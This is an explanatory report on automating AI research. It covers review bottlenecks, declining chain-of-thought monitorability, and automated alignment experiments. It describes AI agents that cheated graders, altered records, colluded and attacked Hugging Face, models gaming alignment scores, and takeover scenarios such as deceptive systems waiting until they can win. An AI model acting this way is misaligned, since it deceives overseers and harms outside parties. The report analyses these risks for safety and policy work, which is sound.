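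There is good evidence that review is already a bottleneck and that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. The evidence for lost skill and inherited flaws is much weaker. Early experiments suggest that AI can also speed up AI safety research, at least on problems that a computer can score.

### More work than people can read

Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which expects its staff to stop writing code and only review what Claude writes. The company could slow its AI systems to the speed at which people can review their work, or review less of it.

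As AI agents do more work, people could quickly run out of time to check it. Suppose a person needs an hour to check what an agent does in a workday. At three agent-workdays per human workday, about what OpenAI reported for August 2026, checking takes three hours a day. At eight, it takes the whole eight-hour day. Now suppose that AI could do everything a researcher does, and that OpenAI ran the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimates its chips could support. If all of the roughly 10,000 people at the frontier labs spent all their time checking this work, each would supervise 700 AI workers and have about 41 seconds to check a day's work from each.

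Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the AI systems that companies hope to use for research. She imagines a head of research whose agents do two years of work in two weeks. The head of research has barely finished reading one AI-written report on the new models when the next one arrives.

People can oversee work without reading all of it, as managers of large organisations always have. If one task in a thousand contains a serious fault, a reviewer who checks 3,000 tasks at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whether the agents did a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. Random checks work much less well for rare faults, and a single sabotaged safety test could do great harm. If such a fault occurs once in a million tasks, the reviewer would have to check 3 million for the same chance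 of seeing one. The review bottleneck is therefore most dangerous if the worst faults are rare or hidden, or if reviewers can't recognise a fault when they see it.

Recognising faults is already difficult. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's AI systems. They expect more automation to mean fewer results in a form people can follow, and less time to review them. They also expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike losing oversight.

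Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, including on the most open-ended tasks. Claude has probably improved, but staff would also step in less often if they paid less attention, and this figure alone isn't enough to tell which explains the decline. Claude's rising success rate doesn't help, because a session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did the task without needing corrections. At OpenAI, at least, people were still stepping in often on the longer tasks.

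### Losing the skill to judge

People learn to check research mostly by doing research. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. The opportunities matter because people often find problems by accident. A researcher who runs an experiment by hand may notice something odd that a summary of the results would leave out.

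The evidence that this is already happening is anecdotal. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours colleagues used to do for each other, such as helping to get a script running, now that people ask Claude instead. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those requests. Asking AI for help saves time, but it also means fewer people learn how things go wrong by fixing them.

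People have given up technical skills before without much harm. Few programmers can read the machine code their programs become, because the tools that produce it rarely make mistakes. AI systems are not that reliable yet. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Losing skills would be dangerous only if people's expertise faded before AI systems became reliable enough not to need it.

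Companies could slow the loss of their staff's research skills by having them regularly do some research without AI. They could also measure the loss, for example by planting known errors in AI-written work every few months and counting how many the staff find. But practice would help less if research methods kept changing. If research ran at ten times today's pace, someone who took a two-week holiday would miss as much progress as is now made in 20 weeks.

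### AI systems that check AI systems

When people can't check all the work, AI can check it instead, and developers already use it widely for this. Toner and colleagues report that language models judge other models' outputs "at massive scale". Developers use these judgements to filter training data, train models to behave safely and grade solutions to problems. AI review is attractive partly because it can catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for example, would have caught bugs that got past the company's engineers.

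How well AI can check the work of other AI depends partly on whether the checker misses the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose AI agents do a million tasks and make a serious mistake in 10,000 of them. A checker that catches 90% of the mistakes leaves 1,000. A second checker that catches 90% of the rest leaves 100. But if the second checker is a copy of the first, it may miss the same 1,000. A company could instead use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, but that model may not understand the work well enough to judge it.

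A checker also needs evidence to examine. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, defines how "monitorable" an AI system is by how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the useful evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Companies typically have one frontier model review another's chain of thought and actions, so that they can stop the second model before it does harm.

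The evidence that human overseers rely on is getting worse. In May 2026 AISI published a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how oversight might degrade in audits of models before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). AISI then tracked what happened in its own tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

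One of these properties is how much reasoning a model has to write down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, and anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible.

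OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own model, Astra. According to the technology publication The Stack, the company's documentation reports a substantial decrease in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that such monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

Monitors can still read some of a model's reasoning. A model that can work for half an hour without notes can't necessarily do so for a week, so it should still write notes on long projects. But many important research decisions are short, such as whether to trust a result or drop an experiment, and models may increasingly make them without writing down their reasons.

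### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks that each agent was supposed to do alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and that the agents were mainly looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

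The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person spending a minute on each would need 29 forty-hour weeks to read them all. So even after the incident, when the investigators knew something had gone wrong, they needed an automated classifier to sort the messages and help them find out what. They found the classifier especially unreliable at telling some kinds of cheating apart.

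The incident is also a warning for companies that hope many separate AI systems will keep one another in check. Of the 533 agents in contact with the group at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. These agents did not behave like independent workers who would restrain each other, though a system assigned to report misbehaviour might act differently.

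The agents cheated to pass a test, which is very different from trying to escape human control, and they were not working on their own successors. Some tried to alter the records of their work, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because companies will rely more on automated checkers like this one as the amount of work grows.

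Stronger security would help, and OpenAI paused some training while it worked on its security. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI has also started requiring stronger evidence throughout training that its models are aligned, meaning they act as their developers intend.

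### Faults that pass to successors

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. While people design the training, they can try to correct misalignment in the next model. If AI systems design the training, a misaligned one could "poison" the development of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it.

A model could pass a flaw to its successor without planning to. Suppose the model that grades training answers scores confident answers slightly higher than correct ones. Its successor learns to sound confident, and then grades the answers that train the next model. Deliberate sabotage would require much more. The model would need aims that extended beyond its current task, the knowledge to give its successor the same aims, and a way to get its changes past every check. Toner and colleagues consider this more speculative, though several people at their workshop emphasised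 it. They add that unwanted goals could arise by accident in training or that malicious people could put them there.

Anthropic warns that misalignment could compound as models build their successors. That depends on how many faults each model passes to the next. Suppose each round of training introduces one new fault and carries over a fixed share of the old ones. If half the old faults carry over, the number of faults levels off at two. If 90% do, it levels off at ten, and if all of them do, it never stops growing. The growth becomes exponential if models with more faults are also worse at catching faults in the models they train.

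Today's models have some influence over their successors. AI judges filter training data, and Toner and colleagues mention an employee at a frontier company who was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand simulated environments for training future models. If some of those environments contain impossible tasks, as OpenAI's tests did, models could learn to score by cheating.

There is far less evidence that a model has deliberately used this influence. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI systems acting outside their intended environment, but they have no comparable example of a model poisoning its successor. Some faults should also disappear without special effort because developers will notice anything that lowers a model's test scores, so the faults most likely to survive are those that no test measures.

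### Automating safety research

The argument so far assumes that oversight methods stay much the same while AI speeds up everything else. But as OpenAI points out, an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. If millions of AI systems can work on making AI more capable, some of them can work on better monitoring, better tests and better ways to train models to behave as intended.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that tested this idea. The agents worked on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, which is the problem people would face with AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labelled a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model learned from the labels. At worst, the larger model would do no better than its teacher. At best, it would do as well as if it had learned from the correct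 answers. The score measures how far it gets from one to the other:

score = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. The task involved judging which of two chatbot replies was better, and their best result closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and closed 97% of the gap. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

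The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods instead of searching for new ones. But a company can easily buy another 800 hours of agent work, while it can't hire and train alignment researchers in a week.

The other limits are more serious. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and they chose this problem because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single objective measure of success. Some agents also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers had to disqualify those results.

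The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it still did about twice as well as the humans, but another strong method made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect their set-up was partly to blame, since they tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way.

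A later experiment at Anthropic had more success with larger models. Claude worked on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public tests. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher.

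Anthropic then gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best method used only about 2,000 training examples. This is strong evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, although people had set the goal and chosen the tests. It also shows that a model may need very little training data to change its successor's behaviour, for better or worse.

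Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating and found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models. The experiment therefore depended on written reasoning, a kind of evidence that AISI finds is weakening.

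### Whether safety work would speed up as much

Automated safety research helps oversight keep up only if it speeds up enough to match capabilities research. This is difficult because safety results are often harder to check. Anthropic describes alignment problems as "fuzzier" than capability problems, and agents have done best where a computer can score the answer.

Safety research could fall behind capability research even as AI speeds up both, if less of it is easily scored. Suppose AI makes easily scored work 20 times faster and leaves everything else at its old pace. By Amdahl's law, if 90% of capability research is easily scored, it speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/20), or about 6.9. If only half of safety research is easily scored, it speeds up by a factor of about 1.9. Both shares are invented, but any large difference between them would have a similar effect.

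A failed method is also easier to spot in capability research than in safety research. If a new training method doesn't make a model better at coding, its coding scores won't improve. But a safety method that merely teaches a model to pass safety tests can get the same score as one that makes it safe. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests in its later experiment only approximate how a model behaves in the real world, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. It also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

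Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If so, people could focus on the measures and leave most of the other work to agents. People would also have more time for vague problems, which currently compete with well-defined ones for a small number of researchers. A good new measure could turn a vague problem into one that thousands of agents can work on.

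AI might eventually help with research that has no simple score. Anthropic suggests that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones could be used to train agents to judge such work. This would be a large step forward, but it is somewhat circular, because people would need good reason to trust the method before relying on judgements they couldn't check themselves. Anthropic also warns of an "alien science", in which AI systems produce ideas that people can no longer verify. For now, its researchers can still work out what the agents did and why.

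A shortage of chips might hold back some safety research less than it holds back research that needs very large training runs. In the April experiment, for example, each run used a small model and took less than two hours. However, the disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that small experiments can mislead in safety research too. Companies also decide how many of their AI researchers work on safety, and under competitive pressure they may prefer to use them for capabilities research.

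Many AI safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with a rapid acceleration in capabilities, according to Fortune. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It is still working towards an automated AI researcher. It has promised to slow or stop work on any system it can't adequately safeguard, but to keep that promise its staff would have to recognise such a system in time.

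## How quickly loss of control could follow

A takeoff would leave staff less time to act after they recognise that an AI system is dangerous. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Yudkowsky thinks it could happen too quickly for anyone to react. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, and they think ordinary institutions can keep people in control. These views differ on how fast AI will improve, and even more on what else would have to go wrong for humans to lose control.

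### Four conditions

Fast progress doesn't take control away from anyone by itself. The argument that it could lead there has four steps:

1. AI research accelerates.
2. Some of the new systems are misaligned.
3. People miss the problem or respond too late.
4. The systems can act in the world well enough that people can't stop them.

If every new system were aligned, a takeoff could still put people out of work or help a small group seize power, but the systems wouldn't escape human control. If people notice a misaligned system in time, the developer can retrain or delete it. If they don't notice but the system can do little outside its data centre, the harm stays limited. Loss of control doesn't require acceleration, since all the other conditions could arise at today's pace.

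Acceleration makes the other conditions more likely. Developers have less time to find flaws in one system before they train the next, and AI becomes able to act effectively in the world sooner. The biggest effect is probably on response times, because AI research gets faster while committees still take as long to make decisions.

Suppose a powerful system has a 30% chance of being misaligned, people have a 20% chance of failing to catch a misaligned system in time, and an uncaught system has a 50% chance of being able to act effectively. The chance of all three is 3%. If a faster pace raises the chance of failing to catch the system in time to 60% and the chance of effective action to 80%, the total rises to about 14%, even though the system is no more likely to be misaligned. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate separately because a system clever enough to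 do great harm would probably also be good at hiding its intentions.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 met most of these conditions on a small scale. OpenAI's agents pursued aims the company hadn't intended and broke into another company's systems, and Der Spiegel (2026) reports that nobody discovered this for several days. But OpenAI could still shut the agents down. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. Shutting down the original data centre would then not be enough to stop them.

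### What a 30-day review would miss

If AI progress ran ten times faster than today, a 30-day government review would span about ten months of progress at today's pace. A 90-day review would span about two and a half years of progress, roughly the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| Delay | Progress during the delay at twice today's pace | Progress during the delay at ten times today's pace |
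| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days to discover an incident | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| 30-day government review | 2 months | 10 months |
| 90-day government review | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year to pass a law | 2 years | 10 years |

The table assumes that the pace stays constant during the delay. If progress were still accelerating, more of it would happen during the delay than the table shows. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months and keeps speeding up. A 30-day review starting then would span as much progress as about 14 months at today's pace, because the pace would double again before the review ended. A 90-day review would run past the date at which the equation gives infinity, so the equation can't describe what the reviewers would face by the end.

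AI could also speed up the review. Suppose testing a model takes 20 days and officials need another 10 to decide what to do. If AI makes the testing ten times faster, the whole review takes 12 days instead of 30. But if AI research also moves ten times faster, those 12 days contain as much progress as 120 days did before, four times as much as during the old review. The reviewers would be further behind despite much better tools, mainly because officials would still need 10 days to decide. Field and colleagues interviewed one professor who expected companies to respond to this kind of delay in their own research by removing the humans.

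Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to handle major challenges far faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Piper similarly argues that if GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 came out a year apart, people would have plenty of time to adapt and change course. At ten times the pace, the models would come out about five weeks apart.

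Writing emergency plans in advance, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would avoid some of the delay. AI also advances this much during a review only if the company keeps working. Some delays slow the AI as well as the humans. If every new model needed a three-month training run, a 30-day review would always finish before the next model arrived. But training time wouldn't provide this protection if developers could make large improvements to a model they had already trained.

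### Sudden, with no second attempt

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden loss of control is partly about speed and partly about how many attempts people get. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that researchers normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again. A misaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

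Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems before then, but he doubts that they can learn enough, because some problems may appear only in dangerous systems. One such problem is an AI that deceives its developers by pretending to be more aligned than it is. He doesn't know how early this would appear compared with other alignment problems, so he guesses somewhere in the middle. In that case, about half of the problems would first arise after AI systems had begun to hide their faults.

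A misaligned system with long-term aims would have good reason to cooperate until it was almost certain to win, so a takeover could be sudden even if the system's abilities had grown gradually. In an interview with GULAN Media (2026), Bostrom pointed out that frontier models can already work out that they might have reason to behave differently in tests than in real use.

To illustrate how a system could win, Yudkowsky imagines one that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a much more intelligent system could do. He also cites AlphaZero as an example of how fast AI can improve. The game-playing program surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing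 against itself. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that in a fast takeoff, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

Go is an unusually favourable example because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games. A system designing microscopic machines would probably have to test them in a laboratory. There is also less room for a sudden jump in ability than Bostrom expected in 2014. He thought a machine that reached human level might quickly become much better by reading the whole internet or buying more hardware. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader objected that developers would already have used these easy gains on the way to human level. Today's models have already learned from much of the internet, and companies already spend enormous sums on chips. Automated research is therefore a more plausible source of a sudden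 jump than either.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) points out that AI already does a lot of AI research but has not so far caused the sharp gain in capabilities that Yudkowsky expects. One commenter replied that this is no surprise, because people still limit how fast the work goes. If so, his prediction will not be properly tested until companies need people much less for this research.

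### Fast, with warnings

Paul Christiano agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to Yudkowsky, he writes that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt "coup" that people have little chance to resist. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects that before any AI system can build microscopic machines, weaker systems will be able to do slightly less impressive things. Developers constantly train models to do impressive work, so he thinks training should weed out systems that hide their abilities. Researchers can also study problems such as deception in weaker systems while mistakes are still survivable.

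Christiano also predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast makes this a good time to check that prediction. AI agents have done well on alignment problems that a computer can score, which fits his prediction, but they have not yet shown the same success on vaguer problems.

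If Christiano is right, developers can deal with alignment one step at a time, handling only the change from each model to the next. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives the example of GPT-3, whose alignment methods don't have to work on GPT-5.4. But acceleration leaves less time for each step. If a step that now takes four months took 12 days, developers would have 12 days to find out what had changed and adjust their methods.

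One of the steps may also be much harder than the others. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Reed (2026), he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Christiano doesn't assume that people would respond well to warnings. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may never force them to solve it. He also thinks AI could go from having large effects to making the world unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it takes only months. He may now expect faster change. In 2022, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2026, a commenter on the reassessment of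 *AGI Ruin* reported hearing from him that a slow takeoff, by his economic definition, was only 40% likely.

*AI 2027* describes how people could see a warning, understand it and still lose control. In the scenario, an AI system that outperforms the best programmers appears in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. That autumn, the leading company's staff find evidence that its best model is misaligned, and a memo about it leaks. A small committee must decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the committee carries on and AI later kills almost everyone, and in the other it slows development and humans keep control. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely these events are, but it illustrates how fear of a rival could keep people from acting on misalignment they have already detected.

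The warnings may also reach very few people. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected models that can do AI research to be kept for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release, though a startup founder thought companies couldn't afford to hold models back. Even if companies release their models, the public may not notice the change of pace. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone by a road who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. Both look extremely fast from the pavement, even though the difference is huge to a driver.

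### Slow enough to manage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policy measures. According to a summary by Aalborg University, they expect AI's effects to unfold gradually over decades and believe existing institutions will be sufficient.

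They separate inventing a technology from putting it to use. Narayanan's slides on the same work, *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product based on it. People then have to adopt the product and adapt their work to it. Automated research speeds up invention, but the later stages depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them.

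Slow adoption could also make AI safer. A hospital or power company would normally want to see a system work reliably on small tasks before trusting it with important ones. A misaligned system might therefore reveal its faults before it had much power. This safeguard is weaker if the system can detect when people are testing it.

Physical delays, such as the time needed to run experiments and obtain specialised materials, could also slow a loss of control. Sandberg (2018) notes that interaction with the physical world may be hard to speed up because large machines respond slowly. AI also depends on people to run power stations and make chips. If a misaligned system killed those people before it had machines to replace them, it would soon stop working.

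How long AI will need people is one of the main points in dispute. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could build its own infrastructure. Christiano thinks the world might go from AI that only does research to "killer robots everywhere" in less than a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about physical and institutional delays, that change should take far longer. Nobody has good evidence about how quickly a superhuman system could build robots and factories, so confidence in any of these estimates seems unjustified.

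Slow adoption is also much less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs. AI companies adopt their own models immediately and use them to build their successors. A system that breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for its victims to adopt AI either. Hugging Face, for example, never decided to use OpenAI's agents. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress.

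Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues for making society more resilient instead of giving governments extraordinary powers over AI. It acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. This reluctance is a problem for their position, because a slow pace helps only if people use the time to prepare.

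### Gradual, without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on humans to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces human labour, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

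A government that raises half its revenue by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI does nearly all the work and the government taxes AI companies instead, much of that reason disappears, even if no law has changed. The companies may then have more influence over the law than voters do, and may use that influence to speed up the replacement of workers.

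People could lose control as AI replaces them, even if no system is misaligned in the usual sense. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, and each decision to replace a person could be sensible on its own. Individual models would pass their safety tests. This process could take decades, but faster AI progress would shorten it.

*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even if a takeoff is smooth and much else goes well, AI systems would eventually see humans moving as slowly as plants, and would find it very hard not to take humans' things. The author isn't very confident in the argument but hasn't seen a convincing reply. One possible reply is that people would have years to notice and could vote to protect themselves while they still had power. This seems right if the change takes 30 years, but it is less convincing if AI replaces most workers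 within one parliamentary term.

So far, the process is easiest to see inside the AI companies. Anthropic's staff, for example, let Claude do a growing share of their research with only high-level supervision. They chose to hand over this work because Claude was useful. In the wider economy, most executives surveyed had seen no effect on employment, so there is little evidence yet that the same thing is happening across society.

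### How to tell the positions apart

The four positions predict different things before any loss of control happens.

| Position | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | The most dangerous systems behave well until they can win | Powerful systems repeatedly making serious takeover attempts that fail |
| Fast but visible | Failures get steadily more serious as systems get stronger, over months or a few years | A huge jump in ability with no weaker version before it |
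| Slow or avoidable | AI's abilities stay far ahead of its real-world use for many years, and ordinary safeguards contain its failures | AI taking over important work in many industries within a year or two |
| Gradual | People lose influence even where every AI system obeys its owner | People keeping their influence after AI does most of the work |

A long period of good behaviour would do little to show whether AI systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it because they think the systems are safe, and Yudkowsky would expect it because he thinks a dangerous system would wait before acting. Researchers would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as what models do when they believe nobody is watching.

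### Whether the warnings of 2026 worked

People saw AI systems misbehave in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face incident, Chan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic on three real-world incidents during its cybersecurity tests and from AISI on unsanctioned behaviour by agents. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often relied on the assumption that a catastrophe would come without meaningful warning, and that this assumption now looks weaker.

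These incidents fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any warning would come from AI too weak to be the real danger. It also predicts that each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last, so people will get used to them. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test and left plenty of evidence, whereas a system planning a takeover would presumably be more careful.

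Against Moloch, a newsletter on AI, describes the hacking in the incident as less surprising than how the agents organised themselves, since they repeatedly found creative ways to share information and help one another escape.

Whether a warning helps depends on how people respond. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that a useful warning must, among other criteria, come early enough for people to react, and concludes that there may never be one that produces an appropriate response. The incidents of 2026 came early enough and had some effect. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its security. In September, fears about AI escaping human control led several heads of AI companies to call for slower progress, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder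 Jack Clark, want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion.

But the companies still plan to automate AI research. Piper points out that they plan less human oversight of their next models, though one might have expected more after the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki wrote in September that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. So the warnings changed security practices and public statements much more than they changed the companies' direction. Even the public call for a slowdown came about two months after the attack, and at ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in 20 months.

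People also have to understand what went wrong. The book's website gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died when the spacecraft caught fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part well enough to find the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers understand their models far less well. They can often train a bad behaviour down to a low rate without knowing what inside the model caused it. The Hugging Face case was somewhat better understood, because investigators found that many agents had impossible tasks, a problem OpenAI can fix. But that doesn't explain why the agents responded by attacking another company.

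The website also warns that a large shock may not lead to a sensible response. It argues that even the possibility that COVID came from a laboratory should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, yet such research continued largely unrestricted. After the attacks of September 11, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, partly because some officials already wanted to. The website concludes that people tend to respond to a crisis with whatever plans they already have. This is a good reason to plan before the next incident, especially if a faster pace leaves only days to respond.

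### Superhuman at some things first

In 2026, AI became superhuman in parts of mathematics and hacking well before it could do everything a person can. Toby Ord considers it a mistake to assume that capabilities will arrive together, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Uneven progress could delay a loss of control, because a system that can prove theorems may still be bad at planning over months, persuading people or running a factory, and it might need all of these to take control. Chan and colleagues think a long period of narrow superhuman ability would give society more time to respond.

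The order in which AI systems gain abilities matters, because hacking would help a system escape a data centre and proving theorems wouldn't. Attackers could also benefit from AI before defenders do. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues note that organisations may slow their own defences, for example by requiring staff to approve a repair before installing it. In biology, AI might help design a virus before developers have good ways to prevent misuse.

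A system might not need general intelligence to become very hard to stop. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one reader imagined an AI that trades shares and arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it on would make them money. People could still turn it off, but the most influential would have strong reasons not to. The AI would need to be very good at finance and at dealing with attempts to stop it, but not at much else.

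AI research also differs from other narrow abilities because a system that excels at it can help produce the abilities that AI still lacks. Suppose AI is superhuman at hacking and research but, at today's pace of progress, is two years away from being able to plan a takeover. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, people have about ten weeks to improve their defences instead of two years.

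## What slowing the process would do

If a takeoff would leave people weeks instead of years to prepare, an obvious response is to slow it down. Companies could put less computing power into AI research, keep new models out of that research for a while, or leave more time between generations of models. Cutting computing power makes the process take longer, but progress can still accelerate. A compulsory wait after each improvement can cap the pace, but only if research stops during the wait. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would probably delay a takeoff by only a few months.

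### Fewer chips, older models or longer gaps

In the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, the number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to its chips. With their estimate of how much extra labour helps, halving the chips available for research makes every doubling of software quality take 2.6 times as long. In their example, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. With half the chips, that would take about 45 months. But *r*, the returns to research effort, stays the same, so progress would still accelerate and eventually reach the same speeds. The equation leaves out experiments, which also need chips, so the real effect could be larger.

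Keeping a new model out of research weakens the feedback. In the same example, a company that uses its new model for research finishes the next doubling in 24% less time than the last. A company that has to keep using the old model takes about twice as long as it did for the last doubling, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

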